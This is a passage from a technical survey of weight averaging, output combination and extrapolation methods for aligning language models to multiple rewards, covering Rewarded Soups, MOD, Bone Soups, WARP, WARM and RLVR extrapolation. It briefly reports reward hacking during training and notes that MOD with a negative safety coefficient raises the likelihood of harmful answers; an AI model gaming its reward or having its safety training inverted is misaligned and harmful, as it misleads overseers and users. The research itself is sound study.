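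Rewarded Soups measured the saving in training by calculating the average reward each method could offer hypothetical users spread evenly over all weightings of two rewards. MORL needed far more than two training runs to match a soup made from two runs.

For image generation, the Rewarded Soups paper used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models of aesthetic quality. One, called ava, was trained on a large photography dataset, and the other, cafe, on a smaller set of photographs and manga images. The soups' front was better than MORL's. The cafe specialist scored poorly on ava, yet averaging it with the ava specialist, at a weight of 10% or 20%, produced a model that scored higher on ava than the ava specialist alone.

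Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging sometimes beats MORL because it also evens out random differences between training runs. If so, part of the advantage comes from comparing an average of two runs with a single run, and averaging several MORL runs might remove that part.

On a simulated humanoid, one specialist was trained to run as fast as possible, and the other was also penalised for large movements. Soups gave a good range of compromises, but a MORL model trained with half the penalty was slightly better. When the task was to locate objects in pictures, training for small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal average of specialists for small, medium and large objects only recovered the starting model's accuracy, and MORL did no better.

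### Conflicting rewards and longer training

In the captioning experiments, soups did better against MORL the more similar the rewards were. With BLEU4 and ROUGE, which are fairly similar, the soups' front was clearly above MORL's. With BLEU1 and ROUGE, the two were level. METEOR, which accepts synonyms, was the outlier because training on it lowered the other scores, and MORL did better when METEOR was one of the rewards.

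A third reward caused a similar problem in image generation. It came from a detector that estimated how likely an image was to be safe for general viewing. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with both measures of aesthetic quality. With all three rewards, MORL scored higher than the soup.

For such cases, Rame and colleagues propose training one MORL model on all the rewards and then training the specialists from it. The specialists would start from a compromise between the rewards and might not have to move as far apart. This adds one training run, but the total is still far smaller than for a full set of MORL models.

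Longer training could also push specialists apart. Rewarded Soups tested this by doubling the number of passes through the data, from two to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. The soups' fronts remained good. The paper concludes that a shared pre-trained starting point is the only condition for linear mode connectivity. That may be true for the range it tested, but four passes with low-rank adapters is a small amount of training. Connectivity alone also does not bring a soup up to the MORL front.

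*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the style of a chatbot's answers. It trained one model for each side of three pairs of opposing preferences, such as friendly versus unfriendly and concise versus informative. A user picks one side of each pair, and the method averages those three models, so it never averages direct opposites. Six models cover only eight combinations, but with ten pairs, 20 models would cover 1,024.

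### Combining outputs instead of weights

Shi and colleagues proposed multi-objective decoding (MOD), which runs all the specialists and combines their probabilities for each token instead of averaging their weights. Its justification extends the two-reward result in the previous section to any number of rewards.

If every specialist is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same reference model and the same penalty β, the optimum for a user with weights μ_i is a normalised product of the specialists' probabilities:

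π*(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · Π π_i(y|x)^μ_i

The formula needs no separate factor for the reference model, because the weights sum to one and all the penalties are equal.

If specialist i was instead trained with penalty β_i and the user wants penalty β, the specialist's exponent becomes μ_i β_i/β and the reference model has exponent 1 − Σ μ_i β_i/β. MOD and DeRa are both cases of this rule, and DeRa is the case with a single specialist.

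Calculating Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer. MOD avoids this by searching for a single good answer, which does not require Z(x). At each step it picks the token with the highest Σ μ_i log π_i, where π_i is the probability that model i assigns to the text so far followed by that token. Like DeRa, MOD is approximate because it chooses one token at a time.

MOD's combination rule depends on the penalty used in training. If training penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, for example, MOD uses a weighted harmonic mean of the probabilities instead of the product.

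Real specialists are not exact optima, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let L be the largest gap, over all answers, between a specialist's log-probability and that of the true optimum. Let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to each specialist and each optimum. The divergence between the product of the real specialists and the ideal product is then at most 2 · e^C · L. This bound is useful only for short answers. Over 200 tokens, an error of 0.02 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to L = 4, which makes the bound at least 8.

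### Two ways for averaged weights to go wrong

Combining outputs avoids the problem of reversed signs from the previous section, because it depends only on what the models compute. An attention layer calculates how much one token should draw on another by multiplying one token's vector by the query matrix W_Q and the other's by the key matrix W_K, then taking the dot product of the results. Reversing the signs of both matrices leaves the dot product unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

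Suppose two specialists have almost the same query and key matrices, and someone reverses the signs of both matrices in one specialist. Averaging with coefficient λ then multiplies each matrix by roughly 2λ − 1, and therefore the attention scores by (2λ − 1)². At λ = 0.5 the scores are near zero, so the layer gives every token nearly equal weight and can no longer pick out the relevant ones.

Shi and colleagues tried this on two versions of T5-large, a model with less than a billion parameters, one trained for relevance and the other for factual accuracy. Soups and MOD performed about equally well at first. After they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, soups did noticeably worse than MOD. The experiment is artificial, but it shows that averaging needs models that have matching weights and behave well.

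The proof that averaging has no general guarantee uses a two-layer network that chooses between three answers, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer equal probability. Answer i scores 1 on reward i and 0 on the other two. The optimal specialist for each reward gives the matching answer a logit of 1 and the other two a logit of 0.

In this network, each logit is a product of weights from the two layers. Averaging multiplies both weights by λ_i, so the soup's logits are λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3². A user with weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs logits that rise in steps of 1/3. If the first logit is zero, the coefficients have to be 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39 instead of the required 1. Starting from a higher logit makes the sum larger, so no soup is optimal for this user.

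The loss in this example is tiny, however. With λ equal to the user's weights, the soup's reward minus the KL penalty is 0.365, compared with an optimum of 0.370.

### What MOD gained, and what it costs

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA-2 7B, using PPO to train the specialists. On Reddit summaries, MOD generally gave better trade-offs than both soups and MORL. On an assistant task with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD beat soups for every pair of rewards but did worse than MORL when balancing harmlessness against humour.

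The paper's headline figure is a 12.8% gain over Rewarded Soups for a user who weights all three rewards equally, but the underlying scores make both methods look worse than this figure suggests.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
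| Soup, equal coefficients | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Soup, 80% humour specialist | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| MOD, 80% humour specialist | −0.09 | 0.48 | 1.55 | 0.65 |

For this user, the humour specialist alone beats both equal mixtures. Picking one of the three specialists at random would average 0.41, slightly more than the equal soup. The soup also scores below the specialists' average on harmlessness and humour, so the connectivity hypothesis fails here. MOD's result is still compatible with its theory, which is about reward minus the KL penalty, because the humour specialist may have moved further from the reference model.

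Shi and colleagues set the soup's coefficients, λ, equal to the user's weights. In the original Rewarded Soups recipe, λ is instead chosen by searching on validation data. Even a search limited to the mixtures they tested would have found a soup with a score of 0.61. The same search would raise MOD's score to 0.65, leaving a gap of about 5%. Soups scored higher than MOD in three of the paper's ten mixed weightings, and all three gave helpfulness a weight of at least 40%.

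In a separate safety experiment on Alpaca-7B, the specialists were trained using DPO with four kinds of penalty, and MOD generally did better than soups with each penalty. With the usual KL penalty, MOD did slightly worse than retraining a model for each weighting.

Shi and colleagues also used the safety models to compare extrapolation in outputs with extrapolation in weights, and found that it could go much further in outputs. They gave the safety model a negative coefficient and the helpfulness model a coefficient above one, so that the two summed to one. With MOD, which combines the models' outputs, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88 as the safety coefficient went from 0 to −4, and the text in the published examples was still readable. Combining the models' weights with the same coefficients produced the same word over and over once the safety coefficient reached −2. The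 MOD result also shows that anyone who holds both models can use the safety-trained one to make harmful answers more likely.

Unlike soups, MOD can combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a programming test and 44 on school mathematics, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. But one of the chat models alone scored 49.5 on mathematics, and equal weights lowered the combination's programming score to 22.0, worse than any of the three models.

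To generate text with three specialists, MOD has to run all three models for every token and keep them all in memory. Sharing one base model and storing only the specialists' adapters reduces the memory needed, but MOD still has to do three sets of calculations per token, while a soup needs only one.

### Training models that average well

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to the weaknesses of soups, keeping the single averaged model but building the averaging into training. It repeatedly draws a random weighting of the rewards, averages its sets of parameters using that weighting, and updates them to improve the mixture's score on the weighted reward. This trains the mixtures that users will later be offered as well as the endpoints.

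Bone Soups keep the separate training runs but train each model on a mixture of rewards. For n rewards, Xie and colleagues train n models, each with a large weight p on a different reward and the remaining weight split equally among the others. With two rewards and p = 0.6, the first model trains on 0.6R1 + 0.4R2 and the second on 0.4R1 + 0.6R2.

The coefficients then have to account for these mixtures. Let B be the matrix whose columns are the reward weights used to train each model. Averaging the models with coefficients λ corresponds to reward weights Bλ, so a user with weights μ should get

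λ = B⁻¹μ

For two rewards, this gives λ1 = (μ1 − 1 + p)/(2p − 1), and λ2 is 1 − λ1. The results at p = 0.6 are not all averages:

| User's weights | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2 and −1 |
| 1 and 0 | 3 and −2 |

Bone Soups average the trained models only for users whose preference weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6. For all other users, the method extrapolates past one of the models. With weights in steps of 0.1, it extrapolates in eight of the eleven settings. It therefore depends on rewards remaining well-behaved outside the segment between the models.

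The two-weight example from the previous section shows both sides of this. The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and each reward has a maximum of zero.

| User's weights | Soup with λ = μ | Bone Soup | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −3.50 | −2.60 | −2.60 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 |

Bone Soups are almost perfect for a user who weights the two rewards equally. They are worse for users who care about only one reward, because the best models lie on a curve and the method extends a straight line. An ordinary soup gives those users exactly the model they want.

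In practice, Xie and colleagues found that their extrapolated models beat the single-reward specialists even on the specialists' own rewards, probably because real specialists are not at their optimum. In a question-answering task, training on factual accuracy alone made the KL divergence rise sharply, which triggered early stopping. Training on a mixture of rewards was steadier and ended with a higher factual accuracy score, even though that reward had less weight. Combining several imperfect reward models may partly offset their errors.

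To choose p, Xie and colleagues train models for 20% of the usual steps with p = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and keep the value that gives the best front. For two rewards, these trials are equivalent to 1.2 full runs, so the method takes up to 3.2 runs, compared with two for an ordinary soup.

Based on the short runs, the researchers chose p = 0.6 for all three pairs of rewards in the question-answering task. After full training, 0.7 was slightly better for one pair and 0.8 for another, but every value of p beat ordinary soups. Eight other reward mixtures, chosen at random, also beat them. The corrected coefficients mattered more than the exact value of p. When the researchers used the new models but set λ = μ, the result for factual accuracy and completeness was worse than an ordinary soup.

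Xie and colleagues measure hypervolume from a low reference point, so here higher is better.

| Base model | Rewards | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Faithful, preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| T5-large | Factual, relevant | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |
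| T5-large | Complete, relevant | 0.82 | – | 0.86 |
| T5-large | Factual, complete | 0.17 | – | 0.20 |

The gains over soups range from 5% to 84%. As in the MOD comparison, the soups' coefficients equal the user's weights, but this matters less here because hypervolume depends on the whole set of models a method produces, not on which user gets which model. Choosing a better λ for each user would therefore hardly change the hypervolume.

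A more serious problem is that Xie and colleagues also apply ExPO to their merged models, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. In a test on the helpful and harmless rewards, this step improved the front. They do not say which scores in the table include it, or whether they also applied it to the rival methods. Part of the reported advantage may therefore come from extrapolation, which a developer could also add to an ordinary soup.

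On the question-answering task, repeat runs with three random seeds gave the same ranking, and GPT-4 also preferred Bone Soups' answers for factual accuracy and relevance. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human ratings.

### How the comparisons depend on who runs them

Shi and colleagues found that MOD clearly beat soups on the assistant task, but this advantage almost disappears in the Bone Soups paper. Using the same base model and the same kinds of reward, Xie and colleagues found that MOD led soups by 2% for one pair of rewards and trailed by 3% for the other. Each group ran its rivals' methods itself and had little reason to search for the best settings for them.

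The ranking also depends on what a developer wants from a front. Xie and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context, which trains one model to take the desired scores as part of its prompt. On summaries it had the largest hypervolume, 1.23 against 1.12 for Bone Soups and 0.61 for ordinary soups. But only six of its settings were on the front, compared with eleven for the others, and changing the requested weights did not always move the rewards in the right direction.

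Soups had a milder form of the same problem. Xie and colleagues compared pairs of settings for the helpful and harmless rewards, and in 16% of the soups' pairs at least one reward was in the wrong order. A user who asked for a slightly more helpful model could get a less helpful one. Soups made no such errors on the other two pairs of rewards for LLaMA-2.

Equal steps in λ also need not produce equal steps in reward, so the soups offered to users can be unevenly spaced in reward. In the captioning experiments by Rame and colleagues, BLEU1 changed linearly with λ, but ROUGE followed a quadratic curve. A developer could correct this without further training by measuring the rewards at many values of λ and offering users the values whose rewards are evenly spaced.

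The experiments by Rame, Shi and Xie and their colleagues used language models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the models in the soups had at most 7 billion. They typically used low-rank adapters and short PPO runs, which keep the specialists' weights close together and so favour averaging. The results are therefore weak evidence about much larger models, or about specialists trained long enough for their weights to move far apart.

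## Averaging back towards the starting model

ExPO improves a model by moving its weights further from the starting model, but other researchers report improvements from averaging the trained weights with the starting ones. Both methods have improved zephyr-7b-beta. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated it by α = 0.1 and raised its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.2% to 11.1%. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged it with its starting checkpoint and raised its win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%.

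The standard error is about one percentage point, so both gains could be due to chance. The judge's scores for this model seem to change little around t = 1, as Liu and colleagues found when they varied t. The better direction then depends on what else changes along the line, such as the model's other abilities and its distance from the starting model.

### What plain averaging preserves

Lin and colleagues (not the group behind *Extrapolation Merging*) wanted to reduce the alignment tax. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then trained it on preferences by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the model was trained on those answers. As its reward rose, it got steadily worse at reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Its scores on common-sense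 questions rose at first and then fell.

A developer can limit this loss by stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or outputs, or training only low-rank adapters. Lin and colleagues tried all of these, and each preserved abilities but reduced the reward. Plain averaging of the starting and trained models gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. Like an averaged model, an early checkpoint has moved only part of the way from the starting model, but at the same reward the averaged model generally kept more of the original abilities.

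They also trained models using PPO with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A stronger penalty reduced the loss of abilities, but averaging gave a much better trade-off.

Another option is to mix pre-training text into preference training to help the model retain its earlier abilities. Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much of this text as preference data. This worked better than averaging for reading comprehension, but worse for common-sense questions and translation. The added text was a tiny sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the pre-training data, so it probably covered some abilities poorly.

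### Why some layers average better than others

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a simple classifier. Suppose two models each rely on n features of the input, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. If both models perform the same task, each has accuracy F((1 − p)√n), where F is an increasing function. Their average has accuracy

F( (1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n_o) )

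If the models share no features, the averaged model is as accurate as one model with 2n features. If they use exactly the same features, averaging does not improve accuracy. If the tasks are unrelated, averaging does not change the accuracy on either.

Answering users well and translating French are different tasks, but both depend on basic features of words, which a language model's early layers tend to represent. Averaging should therefore help most in those layers. To test this, Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the preference-trained weights in the other two. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks. Models trained with DPO and PPO showed the same pattern. This experiment is stronger evidence than the formula, which applies to a classifier far simpler than a transformer.

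Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) gives each block its own mixing ratio while holding the average ratio fixed. To choose the ratios, the method collects about 2,000 high-reward answers from the trained model and finds the ratios that make those answers most likely. HMA gave better trade-offs than plain averaging. With six or nine blocks instead of three, the reward rose but reading comprehension fell, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

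| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Reading comprehension improved by about 1.4 points, and the other abilities by less. The comparison omits the starting models' scores, so it does not show how much of the lost performance HMA recovered.

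Lin and colleagues recommend an average ratio of 0.2. Their formula makes this the trained model's share, but they also report that the averaged model keeps its full reward, which is unlikely with so little preference training in it. The figure may instead be the starting model's share, so a developer should test the trained model at shares of both 0.2 and 0.8.

### How WARP combines three kinds of averaging

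Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, made the move back towards the starting model the last step of a longer procedure. WARP stands for "weight averaged rewarded policies", where a policy is the model that reinforcement learning trains. Rewarded Soups average models trained on different rewards, whereas WARP normally uses one reward throughout. Each round has three steps:

1. Train several copies of the model separately, each with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own weights.
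2. Merge the copies by spherical averaging, which preserves their distance from the starting model.
3. Move the merged model part of the way back towards the weights from which the round began.

The resulting model is the starting point for the next round.

In the first step, the reference model begins as a copy of the starting model. After every training step, it moves slightly towards the current weights θ:

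θ_ema ← (1 − μ)θ_ema + μθ

With μ = 0.01, the reference replaces about 63% of its old weights over 100 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes more than how far it eventually moves. With a fixed reference, the penalty holds the model back more the further it moves away.

The second step works on the weight differences δ1 and δ2 of two copies. If Ω is the angle between them, spherical averaging gives

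θ_merged = θ0 + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] · δ1 + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] · δ2

Ramé and colleagues apply this formula to each layer separately. They trained their copies on the same prompts in different orders, yet the weight differences were nearly perpendicular. Other researchers had found angles of 40° to 80° after supervised fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning produces larger angles because each copy learns from its own answers instead of imitating a shared set of answers.

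The plain average of two perpendicular differences of equal length is 71% as long as either of them, so it lies closer to the starting model. Spherical averaging restores the full length. In an equal mixture, it gives each difference a coefficient of 0.71 instead of 0.5, which puts the result 1.41 times as far from the starting model as the plain average. This is equivalent to applying ExPO to the plain average with α = 0.41, so WARP extrapolates before it interpolates back towards the starting model.

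The third step multiplies the merged change by η, usually 0.3. The whole round multiplies each copy's weight difference by about 0.21.

### What WARP gained

Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on conversation prompts with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. They plotted each model's reward against its KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model. A better method reaches a higher reward at the same KL.

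The moving reference improved this trade-off on its own. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the reward levelled off at about −0.62. With β = 0.01, the model matched the moving reference at low KL, but its reward levelled off at about −0.46. Without a penalty, the reward rose quickly and the KL reached 200 in about 1,000 steps, which Ramé and colleagues attribute largely to reward hacking.

*Model Soup for Better RLHF* likewise argues that a frozen reference limits what a model can discover in training. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested a target between the initial model and the current one, and found a better trade-off than with other online methods on three datasets. But for its own method, the paper plots a blend of the KL from the initial model and the KL from the current model. The current model is always nearby, so this blend is probably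 smaller than the KL from the initial model alone, which would make the method's trade-off look better than it is.

Merging two WARP copies by spherical averaging gave a higher reward than either copy, with a slightly higher KL. Plain averaging raised the reward less but reduced the KL. When Ramé and colleagues moved the merged model back towards the starting model, it had a higher reward at a given KL than the training runs had at any stage. Merging up to five copies improved the results further.

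Moving a single run's weights back towards the starting model helped much less than doing this with the average of separate runs. Averaging four checkpoints from the same run before moving back did not help, so most of WARP's advantage seems to come from combining separate runs. Lin and colleagues found that moving back had a large benefit with only one run, but they measured retained abilities instead of KL and used a smaller model and a different training method.

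Each later round improved the trade-off between reward and KL by less than the one before. Reward scores cannot show whether the answers also kept improving, especially at high KL, where the trained model can exploit the reward model's errors. Ramé and colleagues therefore also compared the answers with those of three Mistral models. The table scores each comparison on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where a positive score favours the Gemma-based model.

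| Model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma "7B" 1.1, Google's release | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round accounts for more than half of the gain over a single run, and the scores stop improving after the third. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as a single run. A fairer test would give ordinary training the same amount of compute, for example by keeping the best of five runs.

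The round 3 model also did better than Gemma 1.1 on six standard benchmarks. It scored 66.8 to Gemma 1.1's 55.6 on GSM8K, where ExPO tended to lower scores, and 57.6 to 56.4 on MMLU. We can't credit all of these gains to averaging, because Google may have trained Gemma 1.1 on different data or with a different reward. Without scores for the supervised model, we also can't tell whether WARP preserved that model's abilities or added new ones.

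WARP does not prevent every side effect. At the same KL, the round 3 model wrote longer answers than the round 1 model, so a model's KL may not reflect a change that users would notice. Ramé and colleagues reduced the problem by training one copy with a small penalty on length and merging it with a copy trained without one. The merged model wrote shorter answers and had a better trade-off between reward and KL.

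### Averaging reward models

Averaging can also be applied to the reward model, whose errors cause reward hacking. *WARM* (Rame, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights into one. The averaged model is meant to cope better with inconsistent human preferences, and with answers unlike those in its training data, which become common as the language model changes. The method relies on the reward models being linearly connected, which is why they share a starting model. It works best if they make different mistakes, which can cancel out. A mistake they all share, such as scoring long answers one point too high, will remain in the average.

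*Alignment Tampering* (2026) found this weakness in a study of how preference training amplifies biases. Biased answers became more common during PPO training with WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking, and the increase was much faster with WARM. All three gave biased answers higher scores than unbiased ones, so averaging had no correct signal to recover.

### Both directions on one plot

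Reward and KL can be compared for every value of t. In the earlier two-answer example, where training raises the better answer's probability from 50% to 70% and only that answer earns a reward of 1, changing t in the output formula gives these results:

| Position t | Average reward | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.082 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.167 |
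| 9 | over 0.99 | 0.689 |

Moving back to t = 0.5 keeps about half of the reward gained in training and removes almost three-quarters of the KL from the starting model. Moving forward to t = 1.5 adds another 40% of that gain but doubles the KL.

Every row in this example is the best possible model for its KL, and ordinary training with a different penalty β would reach the same points. ExPO and averaging back give different points on the same curve, so they don't contradict each other, and neither is the better method here.

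Real models behave similarly in one respect. When Ramé and colleagues moved their merged models back towards the starting model, reward fell slowly at first, while KL fell almost in proportion to the distance. If the reward curve keeps flattening past t = 1, each further step adds less reward per unit of KL.

Ramé and colleagues also show, under some assumptions, that interpolated models lie above the straight line between the two endpoints on the plot. The models in the example also lie above that line, but they are no better than ordinary training. Getting a higher reward than ordinary training reaches at the same KL is a more demanding test. WARP's models passed it against WARP's own training runs, but they took more training compute.

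No clear test has yet compared ExPO with ordinary training at the same KL distance from the starting model. Zheng and colleagues mainly report rewards, win rates and benchmark scores, without KL distances. Their extrapolated 20% run beat the full run, but it may also have moved further from the starting model, because extrapolation lengthened its answers and KL is summed over tokens.

The closest measurement appears to be in *WARP*, which extrapolates merged models to twice their original distance from the starting model. Extrapolating a plain average recovered part of the high-reward region that spherical averaging reached, but still gave a lower reward there. This comparison is between two ways of merging, so it doesn't show how extrapolation compares with ordinary training.

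Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with retrained models, which is closer to the right baseline. The win rates were similar, which suggests that extrapolating outputs saves training but doesn't reach a better trade-off, and extrapolating weights probably does no better.

A direct test would be to train models from the same θ0 with several values of β, save checkpoints along the way, and extrapolate some of them. Measuring each model's KL requires only sampling its answers and running them through the starting model as well. The rewards would need to come from a reward model that wasn't used in training or to choose α. If the extrapolated models had higher rewards than the ordinary ones at equal KL, ExPO would do more than reproduce the effect of a weaker penalty with less compute.

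## Extrapolation after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

An extrapolated model is easier to compare with an ordinarily trained one when a program can check the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems such as mathematics questions with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. An answer receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so training needs no human labels or reward model.

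These results may not carry over to preference training. Wang and colleagues, who studied RLVR in their work on linear dynamics, call it an open question whether training with a learned reward model behaves the same way. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) gives one reason for doubt by measuring how much more a weight difference changes a model's outputs than a random change of the same size. The ratio was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning, 388 to 1,508 for RLVR on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 378 to 22,570 for DPO. In small controlled runs, the ratio fell as DPO training continued but stayed roughly level during RLVR. The same α can therefore have very different effects after RLVR and DPO.

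RLVR is still a cleaner test of weight arithmetic. Accuracy doesn't depend on a judge's bias towards long answers, and researchers can save checkpoints throughout a run and compare a predicted model with the one that training produced. Extrapolation may also have fewer side effects to amplify. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen models on mathematics in different ways. For Qwen3-4B, RLVR raised mathematics accuracy by 10.0 points and average accuracy on other tasks by 0.7. Supervised fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy by 14.9 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 2.9.

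RLVR runs also often use little or no KL penalty, so it is hard to explain the gains from extrapolating them as correcting for an overly strong penalty.

### How straight the path of training is

Most of these runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to each problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Every token in an answer gets the same score, including tokens in any mistaken steps of a correct solution.

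Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the value of each weight over the course of training, leaving out weights that never changed. R² is the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for. In twelve runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87. A random walk with no trend would have an average R² of about 0.44, so the weights' paths have a direction.

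A supervised run had a median of only 0.43, but it also used a different dataset and a learning rate 1,000 times that of most of the RLVR runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the reward. Much of the credit given to individual tokens is accidental and cancels out over many steps, while patterns common to successful answers accumulate. Assuming that the network behaves almost linearly near its starting weights, they show that the average update stays close to

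√(p/(1 − p)) · v

Here p is the share of correct answers, and v is the average direction that makes correct answers more likely, calculated at the start. The direction stays fixed, but the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 2 as p goes from 0.2 to 0.8. The result therefore supports a straight path more strongly than a constant speed.

To test the explanation, they added noise to supervised training by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. This raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, but too much noise lowered it again. Noise seems to be part of the cause, though the median R² was still well below that of the RLVR runs.

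### Predicting a later checkpoint from two earlier ones

If the weights move in a straight line at a constant speed, two checkpoints are enough to predict a third. Let θ(s) be the weights after s training steps. From checkpoints at steps s0 and s1, the prediction is

θ(s) = θ(s0) + t · [θ(s1) − θ(s0)], with t = (s − s0)/(s1 − s0)

When s0 = 0, this is the ExPO formula with t = 1 + α, except that t now corresponds to a particular future step. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, for example, t = 2 gives the predicted weights for step 600 and t = 3 gives those for step 900.

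Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose as the target step moved further away, then fell. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, it peaked at a target of about step 900 (α = 2). ExPO's searches showed the same pattern, with partly trained models tolerating much larger steps than finished ones. The proposed cause of the fall is that two checkpoints give an imperfect estimate of the slope, and extrapolation multiplies the error.

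Alternating blocks of real training steps with blocks of extrapolated steps, which the paper calls periodic re-grounding, limits this error. After 1,200 real training steps, alternating 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones gave 41.2% on AIME24, compared with 38.3% for ordinary training.

The paper's headline speedup of 6.1 times comes from a schedule of 20 trained and 100 extrapolated steps. This schedule passed 38% after 180 trained steps, while ordinary training took 1,100. For a target of 40%, the reported speedup was 1.6 times, using the schedule of 100 trained and 100 extrapolated steps.

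Extrapolation enlarges the sum of many updates, after much of the noise has cancelled. A higher learning rate would not have had the same effect, because individual updates had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of training, so larger steps would mostly have added noise.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated logits, using the same calculation as DeRa but with two checkpoints from one run. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 44.8% for the trained model to 46.7%. On the programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 19.8%, but Wang and colleagues also report 28.6% on that benchmark after 1,200 steps of ordinary training. If the evaluations are comparable, later training reduced the model's programming ability, and extrapolation recovered only a small part of the loss.

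*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tested whether logits change linearly with the weights, the condition for weight and logit extrapolation to agree. It compared released models with linear approximations built from their starting checkpoints. The approximations were close for RLVR models but poor for supervised ones. This kind of check would be useful for preference-trained models, though it tests linearity only up to t = 1.

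### Fitting a line to the start of a run

A method called RELEX uses every early checkpoint instead of two. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, apply it separately to each block of weights:

1. Subtract the starting weights from each early checkpoint, and find the single direction v that accounts for most of these differences.
2. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along v, and fit a straight line, a·s + b, to these distances.
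3. Predict the weights at a later step S as θ0 + (a·S + b)v.

This fit is rank-one because it describes a block's whole path with one direction and one changing number. In a typical block of the smallest model, the first direction accounted for 81% of the variance captured by the top five. Movement along the other four was erratic, so leaving them out removes noise that extrapolation would amplify.

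The researchers trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. RELEX used the first 15% of the run for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test problems.

| Model | Before training | ExPO | Line through two checkpoints | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 67.7% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
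| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
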